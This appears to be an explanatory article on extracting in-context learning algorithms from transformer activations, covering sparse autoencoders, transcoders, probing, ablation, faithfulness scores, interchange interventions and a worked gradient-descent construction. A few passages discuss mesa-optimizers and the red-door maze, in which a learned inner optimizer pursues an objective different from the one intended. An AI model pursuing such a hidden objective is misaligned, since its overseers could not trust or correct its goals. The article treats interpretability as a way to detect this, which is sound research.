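# Extracting learned in-context learning algorithms from network activations with sparse autoencoders

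## Learning in activations, and what a sparse autoencoder does

In-context learning is a trained neural network's ability to improve at a task using examples or feedback in its input, without changing its weights. It is familiar from large language models, which will usually continue the text "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" with "slow", even though the word "opposite" never appears. Researchers call a text like this, with a few completed examples of a task followed by one for the model to complete, a few-shot prompt.

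A neural network computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are set during training, and a prompt doesn't change them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) studied in-context learning in GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. The activations are the intermediate values that the network computes from the text it is given, so they change with each new text. If the pairs hot–cold and big–small in a prompt make "slow" more likely after "fast", whatever the network learned from those pairs must be in its activations, because its weights haven't changed.

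Adding examples to the prompt can improve accuracy considerably. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many examples as would fit in the prompt. Brown and colleagues report that 10 to 100 examples typically fit. Larger models often gained more from having many examples instead of none.

A rule fixed in the weights must determine how the activations incorporate information from the examples. Several research groups have tried to find such rules, separate them from the rest of the network and write them as standalone algorithms. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that splits an activation vector into a small number of parts that a person may be able to name.

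### An outer learning algorithm and an inner one

A network that learns in context involves two learning algorithms. The outer one is the training procedure, usually some form of gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network predicts its training data well. The inner one is whatever procedure the finished weights carry out on the examples in a prompt. Brown and colleagues place it within the forward pass, the run of the network from input to prediction. (Usage varies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attaches "inner" to the pretrained model and "outer" to the examples, while agreeing that the examples leave the weights alone.)

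The inner algorithm need not resemble the outer one. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of how networks combine known parts into new wholes, notes that the inner algorithm may have its own learning rate, its own way of updating, and built-in preferences among possible answers that the outer one lacks. We therefore can't infer that a network runs gradient descent on its prompt because gradient descent trained it, and we have to examine the network's internals to find out.

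*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) coined the term "mesa-optimizer" for one version of this situation. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is the base optimizer, and a network it produces that is itself an optimizer is a mesa-optimizer. "Mesa" comes from a Greek word that the paper glosses as "below", the counterpart of "meta". Programmers write the base objective, which is the training loss, but the mesa-objective, which the network uses to score options in its search, is whatever training happened to find.

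This definition depends on a system's internal structure, so good results don't prove that it is optimizing. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle without doing any search. The definition is also narrower than in-context learning, since a network that merely copied the answer to the most similar earlier question would improve with examples without searching. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean the whole network, and they warn against picturing a second agent inside it. Whether an inner learner occupies a part of the network that could be cut out is therefore a separate, empirical question.

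Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) applied the term "mesa-optimization" to in-context learning in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They hypothesize that training on next-step prediction can teach a transformer to fit a small linear model to the sequence so far and update it as more of the sequence arrives. The small model's parameters would be stored temporarily in the activations. Gradient descent counts as search under the 2019 definition, so the term fits, but a linear fit to a synthetic sequence is very different from the planning systems that made mesa-optimization a safety concern.

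### Recognizing a task and learning one

A large language model has almost certainly seen lists of opposites in training, because they are common in ordinary text. The pairs in the prompt may therefore only indicate which familiar task to perform. Brown and colleagues saw this ambiguity and chose terms that stay neutral on whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from a prompt or recognizes tasks it learned in training.

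Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the two possibilities definitions. Task recognition uses the inputs and the labels but ignores which label belongs to which input:

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

Their example is a prompt of movie reviews, each labelled positive or negative. The model can identify the task from the reviews and the two labels, then use what it learned about sentiment in training, even if some of the labels are wrong. Task learning means learning a mapping from inputs to labels that the model did not have before. If arbitrary symbols replace "positive" and "negative", the model can infer the right answer only from how the reviews and symbols are paired.

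The difference shows up when the answers in the examples are swapped. If the model only recognizes the task, it should still complete "hot → small, big → cold, fast →" with "slow".

Pan and colleagues ran both kinds of test on three families of language models and 16 classification datasets. With labels drawn at random, so the pairing held no information, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models and prompts grew. Even small models scored above chance, and the smallest GPT-3 model did so by about 10 points with eight examples. With arbitrary labels, which they reassigned for every prompt, accuracy rose with model size and the number of examples. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and a 66-billion-parameter model from the OPT family were as accurate as with the true labels in plain words.

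So large models do something beyond recognition, at least on classification. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that these tests cannot show what the models do internally. A model might update an inner model of the task by gradient descent, or it might match the pattern to a concept from pretraining, which they say may be an advanced form of task recognition. The difference matters a lot to anyone hoping to extract a learning algorithm. A recognizer selects among stored tasks, so a list of tasks and cues would fully describe it, whereas a learner has a state and a rule for updating it with each new pair.

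### The parts of a transformer

Most networks in this line of work are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a channel that all layers share. It starts out as an encoding of the token alone. Each layer reads from it through a linear map, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original encoding and everything earlier layers added. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so the residual stream is an obvious place to look for the memory of an inner learner.

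Two kinds of component write to the vectors. One kind, attention heads, moves information between positions. At the last arrow of the prompt, a head compares the current vector with those at earlier positions, converts the comparisons into proportions that sum to one, and uses them to add a mixture of what it reads at those positions. Matrices in the weights determine what counts as a match and what the head copies, but the proportions depend on the text.

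MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. An MLP layer multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and maps the results back to the residual stream. The intermediate numbers are the layer's neurons. Because MLP layers don't move information between positions, the words "hot" and "cold" can affect the prediction after "fast →" only through attention heads. MLP layers can then transform the information the heads bring in.

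### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons usually respond to more than one property of the text, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This makes it harder to find the memory of an inner learner by checking neurons one at a time, because a neuron that tracks the memory may also respond to other things.

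The leading explanation is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in its activation space. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, but a network can represent more features if their directions overlap somewhat. In one experiment, they trained a tiny network to pass five features through two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but began to store more than two when each was rarely active.

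Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other, which is tolerable only if they are rarely active together. Suppose five features have directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, it also produces a value of 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along the other two. Adding a small negative offset and then applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes these unwanted values. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, the value along each of their directions is only 0.19, while the value along the direction between them is 0.62, even though that direction's feature is absent.

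Superposition is probably not the only reason that single neurons respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues first tried to train language models without superposition, including models in which only one neuron fires at a time, but the neurons still did this. They explain the result with a toy case of one on-off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training pushes the neuron to respond to two.

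### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Bricken and colleagues then left the language model as it was and trained a second network on its activations. That second network, the SAE, has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers $f(x)$, one for each latent:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

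The decoder gives every latent $i$ a fixed direction $d_i$ and adds the directions up, each scaled by the strength of its latent:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, the directions and the offsets $b$ to make the following loss small on a great many activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

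The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes latent activity, so that most latents stay at zero on any given vector, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP layer with 512 neurons.

In a small example, a layer has two neurons and its SAE has three latents, with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $d_3 = (0, 1)$. The offsets are zero, and the rows of the encoder matrix are $(1, -0.75)$, $(0, 1.25)$ and $(-1, 1)$. The activation vector to decompose is $x = (5, 4)$.

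- Latent 1: 1 × 5 − 0.75 × 4 = 2
- Latent 2: 0 × 5 + 1.25 × 4 = 5
- Latent 3: −1 × 5 + 1 × 4 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0

The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4), which exactly matches the input with only two of the three latents active. Suppose latent 1 tends to fire on adjectives and latent 2 on lists of opposites. A person can then interpret the activation as "adjective at 2, opposites at 5", which they couldn't do from the neuron values 5 and 4.

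A second exact answer, 5 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), also needs two latents. The loss separates the two answers by their total activity, which is 7 for the first and 9 for the second. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalties are 0.7 and 0.9, so training favours the first. Nothing guarantees that later layers of the network rely on the description with the lower penalty. This is the method's weakness, and it is why control experiments, such as those on untrained networks, matter so much.

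The penalty also makes latents slightly too small. Lowering latent 2 from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the squared error but takes 0.005 off the penalty, so the total loss falls. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this shrinkage bias and lists several designs that avoid it. One of them, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty, keeps the $K$ largest latents for each vector and sets the others to zero.

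An encoder this simple also makes mistakes. Given the vector (0, 1), which is exactly one unit of latent 3, the miniature SAE activates latent 2 as well, at 1.25. Better solvers exist for this kind of problem, but Bricken and colleagues chose the weaker one partly because they feared that a stronger method might find features that the language model itself cannot access.

### What the training leaves out

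An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input, the activations at one place in the network (say, the residual stream after layer 12), from a few latents. The loss does not measure how the network gets from the activations at one place to those at the next. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs disentangle a language model's representations but are not designed to explain the computations that use them.

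This is a serious gap in explaining a learning algorithm. Suppose a latent for opposites has a value of 1 after "hot → cold" and 3 after "big → small". Those values are two states of a memory. The learning rule is the step between them, meaning what the attention heads fetched and how the new pair raised the value. An SAE can help by naming the states, but the researcher has to find the step by other means.

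Observing how latents affect one another on particular texts provides instances of a rule, but a rule has to hold across inputs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates another latent after an MLP layer. An experiment on one text can show that this happens there, but not whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the surname latent sometimes fires in other texts without activating the other latent. Farnik and colleagues address this problem by training two SAEs together, on the input and output of an MLP layer, with an extra penalty that pushes each output latent to depend on few input latents. This takes about twice as much compute as training a single SAE.

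A transcoder is built like an SAE, with many latents of which few are active at once, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. It can therefore replace the layer, and its latents describe the layer's computation.

It is less settled how well transcoders describe an MLP layer's computation. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a transcoder recovered the true vectors better than an SAE did in a model whose MLP computation is known by construction. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many active transcoder latents in late layers are close copies of single neurons, and that the others vary more between training runs. A transcoder may also compute the right output differently from the layer it imitates, a caution that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits to the researcher Chris Olah.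 And since an MLP layer works on one position at a time, its transcoder covers only what happens after attention heads have moved information from the examples to that position. According to *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), SAEs keep one practical advantage because they can work directly on the residual stream, where the outputs of attention and MLP layers add up.

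### Reasons to extract an inner learner

Many researchers simply want to understand how the network works. In their 2021 paper on transformer circuits, Elhage and colleagues compare this effort to turning a compiled program back into source code, and hope it will help explain current safety problems and anticipate future ones. If researchers could read the learning rule inside a model, they could predict how the model would respond to untested sets of examples, including misleading ones.

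Safety researchers have a more specific interest in checking what an inner learner optimizes. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score throughout training, but they lead to different behavior in a maze with blue doors and assorted red objects. If the agent runs a search, its objective is somewhere in its internals before anyone builds that second maze, and a method that could read it would give advance warning. A plausible label on a latent would not be enough to identify the objective, so extraction needs tests of its own.

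An extracted rule might also be useful elsewhere. Von Oswald and colleagues used their account of what transformers do in context to design a new component, the mesa-layer. It computes the best linear fit to a sequence in a single step, whereas simplified, linear attention layers would need a deep stack to approach that fit. The version they describe must go through the sequence in order during training, which suits current hardware badly. They reached that account without an SAE, by working out on paper how a transformer could implement this kind of in-context learning and then looking for signs of the construction in trained models. Their methods included linear probes, which are simple models that read a chosen variable from the activations.

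## What would count as extracting a learning algorithm

To extract a learning algorithm, researchers have to write down what the network stores about the examples, how each new example changes it, and how the network computes an answer from what it has stored. This description has to be precise enough to run outside the network and match it on new tasks. A linear probe is not enough, because it can show that the network's activations contain the numbers a proposed learning rule would need, but not that the network uses those numbers or combines them as the rule requires.

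This breaks down into five tests:

1. Location. Researchers have found the layers, attention heads or directions in activation space that do the learning.
2. Stored variables. They can read from the activations what the network has learned so far.
3. Update rule. They have stated, as a formula or a program, how a new example changes the stored variables.
4. Intervention. Changing the variables inside the network changes its answers as the rule predicts, and control experiments rule out simpler reasons for the effect.
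5. Independent run. The written rule runs without the network and gives the network's answers on tasks that played no part in finding the rule.

The list is a working checklist for the cases in the following sections, not a published standard. It borrows from existing standards for circuits, the sets of components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the older criteria: a circuit should perform nearly as well on its own as the full model does (faithfulness), contain no unnecessary parts (minimality) and include everything the model uses for the behaviour (completeness). In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also want findings to hold up across random seeds and settings, and explanations to help people predict what the model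 will do. The requirement for a written algorithm comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a program counts as a description of a network.

### Two rules that give the same answer

Suppose a network sees pairs of numbers and must predict $y$ for a new $x$. Suppose also that it assumes $y = wx$, so it only has to learn the slope $w$. One candidate for its learning rule is a single step of gradient descent from $w = 0$. With $n$ examples and half the average squared error as the loss,

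$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (y_i - w x_i)^2, \qquad \frac{dL}{dw} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i (y_i - w x_i)$$

At $w = 0$ the derivative is $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i y_i$. A step against it at learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w_{\text{step}} = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i x_i y_i$$

Another candidate is ridge regression, which picks the slope that minimizes the total squared error plus a penalty on steep slopes, $\sum_i (y_i - w x_i)^2 + \lambda w^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

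$$-2\sum_i x_i (y_i - w x_i) + 2\lambda w = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_{\text{ridge}} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \lambda}$$

With a learning rate of 0.2 and a penalty of 5, the two rules agree on one pair of examples and disagree on another:

| Examples | $\sum x_i y_i$ | $\sum x_i^2$ | Gradient step | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 4) | 10 | 5 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 10 / (5 + 5) = 1 |
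| (1, 2), (3, 6) | 20 | 10 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 20 / (10 + 5) = 1.33 |

After the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the gradient step and ridge regression both predict 3 for a new input of 3. After (1, 2) and (3, 6), the gradient step predicts 6 for the same new input and ridge regression predicts 4.

Testing more prompts doesn't necessarily help. With two examples and these settings, the formulas agree whenever $\sum x_i^2 = 5$, whatever the $y$ values are. A network running ridge regression would therefore match the gradient step on all of a thousand prompts with inputs 1 and 2 and random $y$ values. So an independent run is strong evidence only if the test tasks vary the quantities that determine whether competing rules agree, and if researchers also test those rules on the same tasks. This is a practical problem for the proposal that attention layers carry out gradient descent, since ridge regression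 is an obvious alternative.

The two rules also require the network to store different quantities. Both use $\sum x_i y_i$, but the gradient step also uses the number of examples, while ridge regression uses $\sum x_i^2$. Examining the network's activations may therefore show which rule it uses when its outputs do not.

### Removing parts and keeping parts

Researchers usually locate a computation by ablation. They replace a component's activation with zero, its average over many texts, or its value on another prompt, and measure how much worse the model does. If performance falls a lot, the component is necessary for the behaviour, at least to a degree. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, they ablate everything outside it.

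The faithfulness score puts the second experiment on a common scale. In the form that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses, it is

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a measure of performance, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. Suppose the full model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90, the fully ablated model gives it 0.10 and the circuit alone gives it 0.74. The faithfulness is (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.8. The same paper scores completeness by applying this formula to the model with the circuit removed and the rest intact. If the rest gives the right answer a probability of 0.26, the completeness score is 0.2. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness score of 0.

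Both numbers matter because networks often have more than one way to reach an answer. *Sparse Transformer* reports 16 circuits of 20 neurons each, with an average faithfulness of 1.01. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some neurons outside a circuit may be suppressing the answer. But for five of the 16 prompts, the model kept more than a fifth of its probability for the right word after the researchers removed the circuit. As a control, they removed 11 random neurons, which barely changed the probability. Barez and colleagues recommend such a control, using a random set of the same size, for tests of both necessity and sufficiency. They also warn that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

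A circuit's measured faithfulness depends heavily on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The circuit performs indirect object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Cutting individual connections instead of whole components changed the score, and replacing activations with values from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Some choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

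Small denominators make this worse. If the full model scores 0.12 and the fully ablated model 0.10, a circuit that scores 0.16 has a faithfulness of 3. Barez and colleagues describe this weakness in other recovery scores of the same form, and point to a recent alternative that stays between 0 and 1. A bounded score is easier to read, but researchers still have to choose which ablation to use. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) more cautiously measures the same attention heads under removal and under patching in two directions. A single faithfulness figure, such as those for circuits of SAE latents in Gemma 2B, is hard to interpret without knowing which ablation was used.

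### What else breaks

The heads that carry information from the examples may also do other work. If removing them ruins the model's grammar as well as its in-context learning, researchers have found something that in-context learning depends on, but not a separable mechanism. Researchers could remove, move or replace a separable mechanism with predictable effects on in-context learning and little effect on other abilities.

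Barez and colleagues propose a specificity score: the size of the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If removing some attention heads lowers few-shot accuracy, the target, by 40 points and factual recall and grammar, the controls, by 5 points each, the specificity is 40 / 50 = 0.8. If all three fell by 40 points, it would be 0.33.

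The score depends on the choice of controls, and the test is easy to pass when the controls are unrelated tasks. A harder control is the same task without examples. If the model can translate from a plain instruction, and removing the heads also impairs that ability, the heads may be needed for translating rather than for learning from examples.

A learning algorithm can be real without being separable from the rest of the network. A network could run ridge regression on components that also do a dozen other jobs, and a researcher could still describe the rule correctly. But nobody could extract that learner or switch it off without affecting the other jobs, so separability should be judged separately, alongside the five tests.

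### Reading the stored variables

Researchers can test for a stored variable by training a probe to predict it from the activations. But a probe will use anything that correlates with its target. In the regression example, if every prompt has the inputs 1 and 2, then $\sum x_i y_i$ is always ten times the learned slope. A linear probe can predict either quantity equally well, so its accuracy can't show which one the network stores.

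A flexible probe may compute the variable itself from raw information about the prompt. A control task checks for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels. If this kind of probe gets 90% on the real variable and 85% on random labels, its selectivity, as Barez and colleagues use the term, is 5 points, and most of the 90% reflects the probe's own capacity. They also suggest training probes on random representations for comparison.

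Even a selective probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Amnesic probing tests this by deleting the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. A large change suggests that the information matters, though deletion can damage other information too. If the behaviour does not change, the network may still use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

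SAE latents need similar checks. SAEs are trained without labels, which avoids the risk of finding a variable only because the researcher looked for it, but a person still has to decide what each latent means. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built a benchmark for the Mary-and-John task by computing directions from known labels, such as which name comes first. They tested whether GPT-2 small could still do the task when the SAE's reconstructions replaced its activations, and whether it failed when they kept only the average activation plus the reconstruction error, which removes what the SAE had captured. They also tried to change the model's answer by editing a few latents, and checked whether the latents' meanings matched their effects.

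The SAEs found interpretable latents, but these controlled the model less well than the labelled directions did. Makelov and colleagues also observed what they call feature occlusion: when two properties both mattered to the task, an SAE tended to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even if the difference was slight. An SAE could therefore miss an inner learner's running total if it occupies a small part of the activation, even though the network uses it.

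### Interchange interventions

Steering and activation patching can both show that an activation affects the answer. Steering adds a vector the researcher chose, so success shows that the model responds to that vector but not that it normally produces anything like it. Patching copies activations from one run into another, so the values at least come from the network itself. Patching corrupted values into a clean run tests whether the original activation is necessary for the answer, and patching clean values into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore it.

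An interchange intervention is an activation patch whose result is compared with an algorithm's prediction. The researcher picks a base prompt, a donor prompt and one variable in the proposed algorithm. They copy the activations that supposedly hold that variable from the donor run into the base run, then run the rest of the network. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the outputs match.

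With (1, 2), (2, 4) as the base prompt and (1, 2), (3, 6) as the donor, both rules give a slope of 1 before any swap. Swapping in the donor's $\sum x_i y_i$, which is 20, gives a slope of 2 under either rule: 0.1 × 20 for the gradient step and 20 / (5 + 5) for ridge regression. This swap could confirm that the network stores the sum, but not how the network uses it. Swapping in the donor's $\sum x_i^2$ instead, which is 10, distinguishes the rules, because ridge regression then gives 10 / (10 + 5) = 0.67, while the gradient step doesn't use that sum and still gives 1.

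A related method, causal scrubbing, swaps activations between inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is correct, this should leave behaviour unchanged. The examples (1, 4), (3, 2) have the same $\sum x_i y_i = 10$ as (1, 2), (2, 4), so the gradient step gives the same weight for both sets. Ridge regression gives different weights because $\sum x_i^2$ is 10 for the first set and 5 for the second.

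Causal abstraction generalizes this procedure. An algorithm describes a network if, under some map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables, corresponding interventions on the two have matching effects. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that this is all or nothing, which makes it hard to judge a partly correct explanation. A more serious problem is that an arbitrarily complex map can make any algorithm fit any network that solves the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* under a few conditions, mainly that every layer preserves all information about the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that would produce it.

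In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, a flexible non-linear map allowed a simple algorithm for the Mary-and-John task to reach 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their proof amounts to extreme overfitting and doesn't guarantee that such a map can be learned from limited data, but the maps in their experiments were learned and scored well on held-out prompts. A high interchange score is therefore weak evidence that a network implements an algorithm unless the map is simple and the same analysis fails on an untrained network.

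### When several explanations fit

More than one explanation may still pass these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit. They found 85 that did the task perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent logic-gate interpretations per circuit. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and used interchange interventions to look for parts of the network that matched either one. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

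XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, which constrain an explanation very little. A learning rule for regression has to get an unlimited number of prompts right. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when a network had to compute several functions at once, up to about four. But scale alone doesn't remove the problem. They trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

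Some of this variety may be harmless. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five open language models in the Pythia family. The models had to copy the token that had followed a sequence earlier in the prompt, and the researchers varied how common the tokens were. The circuits contained different connections, but connections from a circuit for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same methods did detect a difference in small transformers that had learned two separate rules, so their failure to find separate mechanisms in Pythia is credible. The researchers also tested the circuits strictly, by keeping only the selected connections. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, as many studies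 do, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes the reassuring reading. He ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task under 15,840 combinations of published settings, 7,561 of which produced a usable circuit. He then converted each circuit into a short statement of which layers were responsible and how many components were involved. Two randomly chosen settings gave different statements 73.2% of the time, and one of the two most common statements credited early layers while the other credited late layers. The circuits' functional agreement was barely above chance, so they weren't the same mechanism described differently. When he compared circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits.

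Mahale tested one model on one task. His conclusion doesn't directly contradict that of Bayat Makou and colleagues, because they changed the inputs and kept the discovery method fixed, while he changed the method. Together the results suggest that repeated runs of one method can find interchangeable circuits, but that circuits from different methods may not be interchangeable. It is therefore risky to rest the location test for a learning algorithm on a single discovery method.

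More interventions can sometimes rule out competing explanations. If pathways A and B can each produce the answer, a circuit with only A and a circuit with only B both look faithful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that adding interventions on single components makes the explanation unique in that case. *Position* (2026) recommends that researchers state the assumptions behind their causal claims, such as the assumption that the patched components account for every route to the output.

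Weaker claims are easier to establish. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. Interchange interventions showed that the smallest group of units carrying the answer contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The networks may well run the same algorithm, since these results show where the answer is held, not how the network updates it. The researchers then studied language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters and confirmed 220 of 223 claims about their mechanisms, with a fixed limit on the chance of error. A typical claim was that some set of at most $k$ attention heads carries the answer, which can be true of several sets.

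Whether an explanation must be unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that one can settle for explanations that make it possible to predict and control a network. They add that defenders of interchange methods have given this reply to critics who say the methods can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use. Two rules that agree on every prompt a regression network will receive are equally good for predicting its answers. But agreement on familiar inputs isn't enough to determine what an inner optimizer is optimizing for, as in the red-door maze of Hubinger and colleagues.

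## Small transformers trained on regression: gradient descent across layers

Linear regression is a natural place to attempt an extraction because its learning rules are well known and each fits in a line or two. Researchers train a small transformer on prompts that contain input-output pairs from a linear function, followed by a test input (the query) whose output the network must predict. Each prompt uses a newly drawn function, so the network can't store the answers in its weights and has to work them out from the pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that this setting deliberately leaves out the meaning of language. The task is always regression, so the network only has to infer the particular function from each prompt.

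Most of these experiments date from 2022 to 2024. The best-known claim, from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023), is that each attention layer performs one step of gradient descent on the pairs in the prompt.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, each example is one token, a vector with the input $x_i$ and the output $y_i$ side by side. The test token has its input and a zero in place of the output. The construction uses linear attention, a simplified form that uses raw comparison scores, which can be negative. Standard attention heads first turn these scores into proportions with a function called softmax.

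An attention head computes those scores from two matrices. The query matrix turns the current token into one vector, the key matrix turns each example into another, and the product of the two vectors is the score. The value matrix determines what the head copies from each example. The head multiplies each copied vector by its score, adds them up and adds the total to the current token. To get a gradient step that starts from a slope of zero, the construction sets the matrices as follows:

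- The query and key matrices keep $x$ and erase $y$, so the score between example $i$ and token $j$ is $x_i x_j$.
- The value matrix erases $x$ and keeps $y$ with its sign reversed.
- An output matrix multiplies the total by $\eta/n$, the learning rate divided by the number of examples.

The layer therefore leaves every $x$ alone and changes every $y$:

$$y_j \leftarrow y_j - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\, x_i x_j$$

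The quantity $\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i x_i y_i$ is the slope after one gradient step from zero. The layer subtracts the one-step model's prediction for $x_j$ from each $y_j$, leaving that model's remaining error. The transformer's memory consists of these errors. The slope never appears in the activations as a separate number, so a researcher who looked for it there would miss the memory.

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the test input 3, and $\eta/n = 0.1$, the test token's scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and the copied values are −2 and −4. The layer adds 0.1 × (3 × −2 + 6 × −4) = −3 to the test token. It updates the examples in the same way, so their outputs fall from 2 to 1 and from 4 to 2. A second layer with the same weights starts from these remaining errors and adds 0.1 × (3 × −1 + 6 × −2) = −1.5 to the test token. A final matrix flips the sign to give the prediction.

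| | $y$ of example (1, 2) | $y$ of example (2, 4) | $y$ of test token | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| After layer 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 |

The true answer is 6, since both examples fit $y = 2x$. Each layer halves the remaining error, so a third layer would bring the prediction to 5.25.

The construction excludes the test token from the keys and values. This makes no difference in layer 1, because the token's output entry is still zero. In layer 2 the entry is −3, and if the token attended to itself, it would add 0.1 × 9 × 3 = 2.7 to the entry and lower the prediction to 1.8.

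### Comparing trained layers with the construction

The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training might find different ones. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples, each with an input of ten numbers and a noiseless output. They compared it on 10,000 new tasks with the constructed layer, whose learning rate they had chosen to minimize prediction error rather than to match the trained layer.

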